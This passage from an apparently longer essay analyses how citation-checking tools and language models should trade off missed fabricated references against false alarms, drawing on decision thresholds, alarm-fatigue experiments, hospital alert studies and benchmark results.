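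Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that GPTZero scanned 300 submissions and flagged 90, but its staff confirmed a hallucinated citation in only 50. If the conference had rejected every flagged paper without human review, it would have rejected 40 with no confirmed fabrication. Some of those 40 may have contained real mistakes, such as a missing author, but a missing author is no reason to reject a paper.

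Human review can also fail to catch false alarms. Suppose each ICLR submission had 50 real references and the conference's system wrongly flagged 1% of them, raising about 9,800 false alarms. A single reviewer who wrongly confirmed 1% of those flags would have labeled about 98 real references as fabricated, nearly all of them probably in different papers.

### Pass, review or declare?

A verifier that can send doubtful citations to a person has three choices. Chow's work on the reject option gives the general rule. As before, r is the cost of a review and m the cost of a miss. Let a be the cost of wrongly declaring a grounded citation fabricated, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the probability of fabrication is p, the average costs are:

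- p × m for passing the citation
- r for reviewing it
- (1 − p) × a for declaring it fabricated without review

Let p be the probability that a citation is fabricated, and let r, m and a be the losses from a review, a missed fabrication and a false alarm. Passing the citation has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when p is below r / m. Declaring it fabricated has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when (1 − p) × a is below r, or equivalently when p is above 1 − r / a. A person should review everything in between.

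Suppose a review takes 5 minutes, a miss costs the equivalent of 500 and a wrongful declaration 250. The two thresholds are 5 / 500 = 0.01 and 1 − 5 / 250 = 0.98. These are the average costs in minutes:

| Chance of fabrication | Pass | Review | Declare fabricated | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 5 | 249 | Pass |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 225 | Review |
| 50% | 250 | 5 | 125 | Review |
| 90% | 450 | 5 | 25 | Review |
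| 99% | 495 | 5 | 2.5 | Declare |

Without human review, the verifier would have to label a citation fabricated whenever p was above a / (a + m), or one in three. Among citations with a 50% chance of being fabricated, half of the accused authors would be innocent. Review is worthwhile here if it takes less than about 167 minutes. If it takes longer, the two thresholds cross and no citation is worth sending to a person.

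The upper threshold depends heavily on the penalty. In this table r is still 5 and m is still 500, and the values of a are only illustrative:

| Result of a wrongful declaration | a, in minutes | Review above | Declare above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author spends an hour defending the reference | 60 | 0.01 | 0.917 |
| The author loses about four hours | 250 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Rejection costs the author 40 hours | 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.998 |
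| A ban costs the author 500 hours | 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.9998 |

A flag that only the author sees hardly needs a separate review, because the author does the reviewing. If a false alarm takes the author 5 minutes, as long as a review would, the verifier can flag every citation with more than about a 1% chance of being fabricated.

### Could a verifier be accurate enough to skip the review?

With an upper threshold of 0.98, a conference could act on the average flag only if at least 98% of flags were correct. To meet that requirement at 2% prevalence, a verifier that catches 91% of fabrications would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 2,600.

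GPT-5.2 may come close to a low enough false-positive rate. The Decoder reports that it caught about 91% of the fake citations in a controlled test by CiteAudit's developers and wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine ones, whereas CiteAudit's own system flagged 167. Even with no false alarms in 3,586 references, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,200, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was low enough, the developers would need about 7,900 genuine references with no false alarms. Those references would also have to include translated titles and obscure works, or the test would not measure the risk to the authors most likely to be wrongly flagged.

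For a ban that results in 500 lost hours, the required rate is about 1 in 320,000. No citation benchmark described so far is nearly large enough to demonstrate a rate that low, and a review takes only five minutes.

### What if the reviewers make mistakes?

In the table of penalties, the lower threshold stays at 0.01 however harsh the penalty is. This holds only if reviewers never confirm a false alarm. Suppose they wrongly confirm a share w of the grounded citations they see, and recognise every fabrication. A review then costs r + (1 − p) × w × a on average, and it is worthwhile when

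p > (r + w × a) / (m + w × a).

With w at 1% and a at 250, the threshold rises only from 1% to 1.5%. With the 500-hour ban, it rises to 38%, so a citation with a 20% chance of being fabricated should pass without review, because the risk of banning an innocent author outweighs the benefit of catching a fabrication. An editor who cannot ban anyone could sensibly review the same citation.

Adding reviewers can lower the threshold again. If three people have to agree and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful confirmation falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. Even for the ban, the threshold returns to about 1% if the second and third reviewers look only at what the previous reviewer confirmed.

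Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because three people who search the same databases for the same translated title will probably all fail to find it. An author who really read an archival document or an obscure workshop paper can often produce a copy, so it makes sense to ask the author before imposing a penalty. ICLR and arXiv both allow appeals, but only after the decision, when the author may already have lost a place at the conference or months of access.

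An author's explanation alone should not settle the matter; a copy of the cited work is much better evidence. Retraction Watch describes an author who said the nonexistent references in her article had been submitted in error. She then supplied two more lists, the first of which contained more nonexistent sources.

### How sure does a court have to be?

Criminal law weighs the two errors in the opposite direction from most arguments for sensitive verifiers. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as a cost ratio, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so R is 1/10. The usual formula gives

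threshold = 1 / (1 + 1/10) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

The same formula can give very different thresholds. An editor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag at 0.1, while a court using Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio should convict only above 0.91. In civil cases, where a mistake in either direction is usually considered about equally bad, the formula gives 0.5, which matches the common rule that the more probable account wins. However, courts do not convict at a fixed probability, and nobody has shown that ten is the right number.

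The legal system also uses different thresholds at different stages. The police can start asking questions on a suspicion that would never support a conviction. A conference can have a person look up every reference with a 2% chance of being fabricated, and still refuse to reject a paper until it is almost certain that a reference is fabricated. arXiv's requirement of "incontrovertible evidence" for a year's ban sounds even stricter than Blackstone's ratio, and it should be. That requirement is no reason for arXiv to make its detection algorithm less sensitive, as long as competent reviewers check each flag and do not treat it as proof.

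## Do frequent false alarms make people stop checking?

A flag catches a fabrication only if someone then checks the citation. A person who has cleared twenty false alarms in a row may clear the next flag without checking and miss a real fabrication. If that happens often enough, a verifier with a lower threshold will flag more fabrications, but people will catch fewer.

As a formula,

share of fabrications finally caught = detection rate × s,

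where s is again the share of flagged fabrications that the checker recognises. Take 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated, and one verifier at two thresholds. All the figures are invented, including the fall in s:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 10% |
| Flags | 45 | 117 |
| Precision | 36% | 16% |
| s | 95% | 70% |
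| Fabrications finally caught | 76% | 66.5% |

The lower threshold creates 72 more flags to check, yet the checkers catch about two fewer fabrications. This result requires a fairly large fall in s. If s fell only to 90%, the checkers would catch 85.5% of the fabrications with the lower threshold. If s fell to 80%, they would catch the same number with either threshold.

Nobody seems to have measured s for citation flags, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of alarm.

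### What do people do when most alarms are false?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore an alarm that is often false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

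Matching works badly when reviewers can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of flags are right and a reviewer looks up a random quarter of all flags, then s, the share of flagged fabrications the reviewer finds, is also a quarter. It falls to the verifier's precision. In the invented example, the reviewer would then catch 28% of fabrications at the higher threshold and 15% at the lower one.

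A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, though, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 students did quality control in a simulated chemical plant, along with other tasks. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct. These were the results when only 10% were:

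| Experiment | Could students check an alarm? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked almost all of them |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Still checked most of them |
| 4 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most of them |

The students in the first experiment gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so they lost no more by missing a fault than by acting on a false alarm. With no way to check, their best strategy was to ignore alarms that were 90% false. Once they could check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and it returned only when they were busy. Even then, checking was the most common response when 30% of alarms were correct.

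This result supports sensitive verifiers, but only to a limited extent. The check in the experiment took eight seconds and always gave the right answer, whereas checking a citation can take five minutes, and a search for an obscure paper may not give the right answer. The students also made at most 200 decisions after their training, while a journal editor may have to clear flags for years.

High precision caused a different problem in the second experiment, where students whose alarms were 90% correct often acted on them without checking. They made the right decision on 87% of alarms, compared with 98% in the group whose alarms were 10% correct. So if a verifier's flags are nearly always right, reviewers may stop checking them and penalize the few authors whose flagged references are real.

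### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm goes off, from reliance, which means doing nothing while it stays silent. A citation verifier's user complies by following up on a flag and relies by leaving a passed citation alone. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory on 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm went off for all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

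| Alarm | Average response time to a failure | Announced failures that students reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 96% |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 93% |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 100% |

The group with many false alarms responded more slowly than students with no alarm and was worse at telling failures from normal readings. It wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms. Its tracking suffered even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Manzey and colleagues did not find this effect on reliance, so the evidence for it is mixed.

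Students whose alarm missed most failures found about 95% of those failures themselves. Overall, they detected about 96% of failures, compared with 93% in the group whose alarm missed nothing. The difference is small and each group had only about eight students, but it is the opposite of what the case for sensitive verifiers implies.

I would expect citations to work differently. </br>

The students knew that their alarm missed failures, so they watched the gauge, and after each trial the screen showed them whether they had been right. Nobody tells an editor which of the passed citations were fabricated, so users of a verifier see its false alarms every day but almost never see its misses. They may lose faith in its flags while continuing to trust its passes.

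People are more likely to stop checking the references a verifier passes when fabrications are rare. On HALLMARK, Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the bad references, but if only 2% of references were bad, about 98.9% of those it passes would be real. Someone who spot-checked 50 of them would have a 57% chance of finding no fabrication. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked almost none of the cases without an alarm when 2% of those cases contained a fault, but checked about 40% of them when 7% did.

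*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in a model's answer, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. This is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Many reviewers also do little checking to begin with. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

### Do clinicians ignore medication alerts?

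The largest body of evidence from real work comes from hospitals. Prescribing software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact, but they can override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%.

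In some hospitals, prescribers usually override even severe warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. But when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

We therefore can't learn much about s from an override rate. If 27% of a verifier's flags are right, a perfect checker will dismiss the other 73%. Doctors are also right to dismiss many medication alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers chose the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts.

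*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* allows a rough estimate of s. Primary-care providers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts and overrode the rest. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 31.8% of them inappropriate. If that share held for all overrides, and every accepted alert deserved acceptance, then

s = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.318) ≈ 0.68.

That is close to the 70% in the invented example. But neither assumption is safe, because the reviewed overrides came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, and some of the accepted alerts were probably unnecessary. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so s must vary widely between hospitals.

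Alerts that clinicians usually override can still prevent some errors. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all of them found that alerts improved prescribing.

It is also hard to show that the number of alerts causes the overrides. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, an override was more likely with each additional alert. Clinicians may have grown tired of the alerts, but some repeat alerts were for refills of a drug the patient already tolerated, and overriding those could be sensible.

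### Do warnings on AI answers make people check?

In recent experiments, people have read text written by language models with warnings on it. In one, reported in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions using a model's answers about fictional company documents, which they could open to check. GPT-5 had flagged sentences in the answers that the documents contradicted or did not support.

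| Display | Quiz accuracy | Document views per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | |
| One colour for all flagged sentences | 84.4% | |
| A different colour for each type of problem | 87.5% | 12.25 |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% | 9.08 |

Highlights clearly helped. The written explanations did not help further, and they may have led people to open the documents less often, though the evidence is weak. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on some answers. Accuracy was 78.6% on those and 90.0% on answers with correct labels, but the two sets used different questions.

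These highlights were far more reliable than most citation flags would be. According to the researchers' labels, GPT-5 flagged every hallucinated sentence and 3.8% of the supported ones. Since 17% of the sentences were hallucinated, about 85% of the flags were correct. The experiment shows that people use reliable flags, but it didn't test what they do when five out of six flags are wrong.

A larger experiment found no gain in accuracy from marking uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The other three saw them for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for individual words. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

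Participants checked less when reasoning steps were marked. They clicked a source link for 31.8% of the questions, down from 55.7% without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Marks on individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. People seem to have used the marks as a substitute for checking, even though the marks were the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident.

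Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed similar experiments and found that general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had the weakest effects. Cues that made checking easier worked better. None of the studies they list tested flags on citations, and neither did the two experiments above, so applying any of these results to a citation verifier is an inference.

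In interviews reported in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), participants thought AI could help them verify citations but were reluctant to rely on its judgement. This reluctance might protect authors from false accusations, but it might also lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags.

### Can better warnings keep people checking?

One remedy is to grade flags by urgency. In the invented example, the verifier could mark the 45 flags above the higher threshold as urgent and the other 72 as minor. The urgent group contains 16 fabrications and the minor group 3. If checkers recognise 95% of the urgent fabrications and 70% of the minor ones, they catch 17.3 of the 20 fabrications, or 86.5%, which is more than with either single threshold. Even if they ignored every minor flag, they would still catch 76%, provided that the minor flags didn't make them careless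 about the urgent ones.

*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded alerts by severity, and 34% of them at the hospital that didn't. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways that affected acceptance.

Grading could also backfire if a high grade sounds like an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when it called a statement deceptive. A flag worded "no matching record found" may therefore work better than "98% likely to be fabricated", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

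Showing the evidence beside the flag has stronger support, because the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished when Manzey and colleagues let students check alarms quickly. The kind of evidence probably matters. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. For the Copilot reference, a verifier could show the publisher's record with the three real authors next to the three invented ones, and a reviewer could check the flag in seconds. A wholly invented paper is harder to check because it has no record, so the verifier can only list its failed searches, which the reviewer may have to repeat.

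A third remedy is to cap the number of flags per document. Nobody seems to have tested this for citations, and the evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. But according to the meta-analysis that found a 90% override rate, rates stayed high even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Cutting alerts probably helps only if the remaining ones are more often right.

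Because fabrications cluster, a cap on flags also hides the most flags in the papers that most need checking. If a paper has eight fabricated references and the verifier may show only three flags, at least five fabrications stay hidden. This does little harm at a conference that rejects a paper over a single confirmed fabrication. But an author correcting a draft needs to find all eight, so the verifier should show the remaining flags once the author confirms the first fabrication.

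## How can a verifier catch more without more false alarms?

Lowering the threshold catches more fabrications but also causes more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors. In the earlier example of ten citations, a real workshop paper scored 0.60 because the databases lacked it, and a real title with invented authors scored 0.45. Any threshold that caught the invented authors also flagged the workshop paper. A web search might have found the workshop paper and lowered its score, and comparing the invented authors with the publisher's record would have raised the other citation's score. A threshold between the two new scores would then get both right.

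### What does it mean if a database lacks the paper?

Kim and colleagues looked up every reference in HALLMARK's development set, the 1,119 entries behind the main comparison, in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. They counted a database as having the work if it returned a title at least 85% similar, and then applied three rules to the same results. The last row is their own tool, bibtex-updater:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
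|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any of the three lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |

The first three rules apply different thresholds to the same score, the number of databases that lack the title, so switching between them only reduces missed fabrications by adding false alarms, or the reverse. bibtex-updater adds evidence by checking whether the closest record it can find contradicts the reference on DOI, title, authors, year or venue. It catches more than three times as many bad references as the all-three rule, with almost the same false-positive rate.

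The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because bibtex-updater searches a somewhat different set of databases. But many of the benchmark's bad references pair a real title with the wrong authors or venue, and a title search can't catch those, whichever databases it uses.

The any-database rule does badly because the databases cover different works, so real papers are often missing from one of them. Crossref lists works that have a DOI, and more than half of HALLMARK's valid references have none, since the bibliographic records for ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS papers don't include one. arXiv lacks papers whose authors never posted a preprint.

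Language models with search tools tend to follow the any-database rule without being instructed to. Kim and colleagues found that these models often flag a reference as soon as one lookup returns nothing, which largely explains their false-positive rates of 43% to 48% in the main table.

Combining several models' verdicts has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues flagged every reference that any of twelve models had flagged, they caught 99.5% of the bad references but also flagged 88.1% of the valid ones. Requiring at least seven votes caught 77.9% of the bad references and flagged 19.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 alone did better on both measures.

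### What if the lookup itself fails?

A lookup that never completes provides no evidence about the reference, but a poorly designed verifier may record it as "no match". In Kim and colleagues' tests, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key on every request. With proper access to the databases and slower requests, the share of references with at least one unfinished lookup fell from 53.7% to 10.0%. The run also got faster because the program spent less time on retries.

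Parsing errors can cause false alarms by making the verifier search for the wrong thing. In İlter's first audit, some of the entries that matched nothing were fragments of tables, not references. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) report that a rule-based parser extracted the authors correctly for 85.6% of references, and that having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Even with the best parser, their verifier, CiteTracer, called 6.8% of real references fabricated when it read them from a PDF, compared with 3.3% when it received them as structured BibTeX entries.

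These problems add up in ordinary documents. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports a test of five free tools on 104 hand-checked references from three documents:

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

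Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but even the lowest false-positive rate among them was 28%. HalRef flagged a larger share of the real references than of the problematic ones. All five tools consult several databases, and Hallucinator consults at least nine, so adding databases is not enough to prevent false alarms.

General-purpose chatbots may already do better. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 achieved high recall on 100 citations from student dissertations. But only 20 of the citations were fabricated, and with a sample that small, even a chatbot that caught all 20 could still miss one in eight fabrications in general use.

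### Does a second stage help?

A verifier can settle the clear cases with little effort and put more into the rest. Kim and colleagues built a pipeline that does this. Its first stage is bibtex-updater, and its second is a language model that can make up to five lookups per reference. On the development set, the first stage labeled 384 references fabricated and 498 valid. It sent the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labeled 151 fabricated and 2 valid and left 84 undecided.

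If undecided references count as flags, the pipeline has a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. On HALLMARK's second public test set, the rates are 99.0% and 5.8%. In the main table, when Sonnet decides when to use the same tool, its detection rate is also 99.0%, but its false-positive rate is 43.1%.

These figures are an upper bound, because Kim and colleagues developed the first-stage tool alongside the benchmark. The tool also benefits from searching databases, since nearly all of the benchmark's valid references are easy to find there.

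The good result on the development set comes almost entirely from the first stage, which had already passed nearly every valid reference. Sonnet cleared only two of the 237 references it received. Flagging all 237 would have caught at least as many bad references, with a false-positive rate of at most 4.1%. GPT-5.1 in the same role cleared eleven, at least ten of which were bad.

The second stage had much more to do in biomedicine, where the first stage couldn't settle 71% of 152 valid references. The first stage's matching rules are designed for full author names and a single publication year, but biomedical records often have initials and separate online and print dates. Flagging everything unsettled would have given a false-positive rate of about 82%. Sonnet lowered that to 18.9%, which is still too high for a conference, while the pipeline still caught 97.5% of the bad references.

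Other verifiers also search further before they flag. CiteTracer checks its stored records, then any link in the reference, then eight scholarly sources and finally the web, stopping early only if it finds enough evidence that the reference is real. *GhostCite* adds a step in which a language model parses the reference again and the search restarts. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a model with web search rechecks whatever OpenAlex could not confirm. Two experts agreed with 93% of the final labels in a sample of 200. Since most references are real and easy to find, only a minority need the long searches.

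Stopping early is risky if the only evidence is a working link, because the link may lead to an unrelated paper. In the verifier built by Khajavi and colleagues, a second model therefore reviews any citation whose link leads to a real paper with a different title.

### Why do language models flag recent papers?

A model without search has trouble telling a real paper published after its training data ends from an invented one, because neither is in that data. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, wrongly flagged 75.9% of them, including 99.3% of those from 2025. It had wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid references in the development set, nearly all of which were from 2021 to 2023.

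A later training cutoff helps. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, and it flagged 41.3% of the newer papers. It still flagged 28% of those from 2024, which its training data should have covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 flagged 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers, about the same as their rates for older papers when Kim and colleagues tested both in May.

Opus may have memorised the newer papers, so the researchers gave it titles and years and asked for the authors. It accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it could not name, which suggests it doesn't treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. But every model eventually has to check papers newer than its training data. Kim and colleagues tried 18 verifiers on 35 preprints from February 2026, and 15 of the verifiers flagged every preprint.

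They also tried adding a note to the prompt. It reminded the model that its training data has a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer or if it could not recall the paper with confidence. The false-positive rates after the change cover only the references on which the model still gave a verdict:

| Model | False-positive rate on recent papers, before | After | Recent references left undecided | Older references left undecided |
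|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1's perfect score is based on about 25 references. If a person has to look up everything it left undecided, the new prompt creates more work than the old false alarms did. Sonnet's response was the most useful because the model became cautious mainly about recent papers, but it still left half of those papers for someone else to check.

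A search could settle those cases, but it has to include more than the usual indexes. Kim and colleagues note that Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new preprint, while arXiv's search has it immediately. A simpler fix, putting today's date in the prompt, might prevent many of the false alarms based on a paper's date. In 89% of their false alarms on a set of biomedical papers dated 2026, the models gave the date as the reason, for example that 2026 was in the future.

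### What can a verifier report besides real or fake?

A wrong year should be handled differently from an invented paper, but a verifier with only two verdicts has to treat them alike. About a quarter of HALLMARK's bad references cite real works with errors such as the wrong conference. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions classify a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a remotely similar title, and they explicitly exclude swapped author lists. The Copilot reference would probably not count as hallucinated under that rule.

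GPTZero's tool has five classes. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, define them roughly as follows:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exist | Authors and title match a real source |
| Exist with minor issues | The source is real, but a detail such as the year is wrong |
| Fake | The authors or the title do not match |
| Unknown | The tool has no way to check, as with private letters or unpublished notes |
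| Unsure | None of the other classes fits |

The tool compares titles by meaning as well as spelling, because spelling alone cannot separate a harmless one-word difference from one that matters. The first Harry Potter book has "Philosopher's Stone" in its British title and "Sorcerer's Stone" in its American one, so that difference is harmless, but changing "Dragon" to "Golden" in *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* gives a different work.

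In the company's own test on 419 real references from published papers, the tool labelled 2 as fake, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It also found only a partial match for 26 and could not verify 2 others. An editor who investigated all of these would have 30 false alarms, or 7.2% of the references. On a separate set of 98 difficult references, the tool identified 49 of the 52 fakes.

CiteTracer classifies each reference as "real", "potential" or "hallucinated". "Potential" covers cases that a person should check, such as a nickname in place of an author's first name, a blog post, or a page number that no database records. Li and colleagues included 271 such references in their benchmark, and CiteTracer classified all of them correctly. GPT-5.5, given the same definitions, classified 174 of them as hallucinated. However, the benchmark favours CiteTracer because the same team designed the classes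 for both.

Li and colleagues also tested 957 fabricated references from papers that ICLR and another conference had rejected. CiteTracer labeled 929 hallucinated and 28 potential, and passed none. Its detection rate is 97.1% if the 28 count as misses and 100% if they count as detections. Both figures may be too high, because the set includes only fabrications that the conferences had already caught.

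Links need a similar distinction, since a dead link may once have led to a real page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes urlhealth, a tool that looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The tool reports a link as dead if the archive has a copy and as probably invented if it doesn't. Of the links from OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% did not work, but only 3.5% had no archived copy. A checker that flagged every broken link as invented would have been wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. GPTZero's rules risk this error because they class a reference as fake if it consists only of a broken link.

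The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved will look invented. urlhealth also labels links "unknown" when they return some other error, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

### Does an unresolved verdict count as a flag?

The answer can change a tool's published error rates a great deal. bibtex-updater left 154 of the 1,119 development references unresolved, and Kim and colleagues scored it in three ways:

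| Unresolved references | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% | 26.6% |
| Counted as passes | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| Counted as flags | 98.7% | 14.0% | 12.6% |

The tool looks nearly perfect in the first row, but that row excludes unresolved references, which someone still has to deal with. A verifier could score very well on this measure by attempting only easy cases. The other two rows show what would happen if an editor ignored the unresolved references or checked them all.

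If 2% of references are fabricated, flagging the unresolved ones catches about 3.3 more fabrications per 1,000 references and adds about 87 false alarms. That is worthwhile if R, the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, is above about 26. If R is lower, the editor should let the unresolved references pass, since only about 4% of them are fabricated.

Unresolved references from a chatbot deserve much more suspicion. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a pipeline that checked references written by language models and left those with middling match scores unresolved. In a hand check of 35 of these, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. A program that drafts its own references should therefore replace the unresolved ones along with the flagged ones.

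## Does the argument hold when the source is real but may not support the claim?

A verifier can confirm that a paper exists and still pass a false statement about it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A language model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the right details, but that paper says the answers should not change over time.

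A citation is unsupported when its source is real but doesn't back the claim. When a verifier checks support, a miss is an unsupported citation that it passes, and a false alarm is a supported one that it flags. The threshold formulas still apply, but their inputs change.

### How does a verifier check support?

Fan and colleagues built a checker for chatbot answers. A language model first splits an answer into single claims, each with its reference. The checker then searches the web up to five times per claim and downloads the pages or PDFs that look most useful. It keeps the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total. A language model then uses these passages to check whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

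A good citation may look unsupported if the checker doesn't select the passage that supports it, such as a footnote. SAFE, an older method that reads only the snippets a search engine returns, agreed with human judges on support less often, 81.8% of the time compared with 87.9%.

A person settling a flag also has to read the source. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to label about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. That is about five minutes per claim, no longer than the time assumed earlier for looking up a reference. But the students could read a paper once and then judge several claims about it. An editor checking a single claim has to read an unfamiliar paper just for that claim. Half an hour seems a reasonable guess, and a long court decision could take more.

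### What does the extra reading do to the threshold?

The journal described earlier had a threshold of 4.2%, with five minutes per check (r), a checker who recognises 80% of flagged errors (s) and 150 minutes lost per miss (m). If a check takes half an hour, the cost ratio falls from 30 to 5 and the threshold rises to 25%. If the checker also recognises only 60% of the unsupported citations, the threshold rises to 33%.

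The harm done by a miss changes too, but it's hard to say in which direction. A reader who follows an unsupported citation doesn't waste time searching for a paper that doesn't exist, but a false account of a real source is easier to believe. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, consider misstated content the citation error most likely to distort the outcome of a court case. If m doubles to 300 minutes, the 33% threshold falls back to 17%.

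### Do competent readers agree?

The two students agreed on 92.5% of their judgements about whether the source supported the claim and 93.5% of their judgements about whether the reference itself was right, so they disagreed about support only slightly more often. With about 120 claims, however, a difference of one percentage point is roughly one claim.

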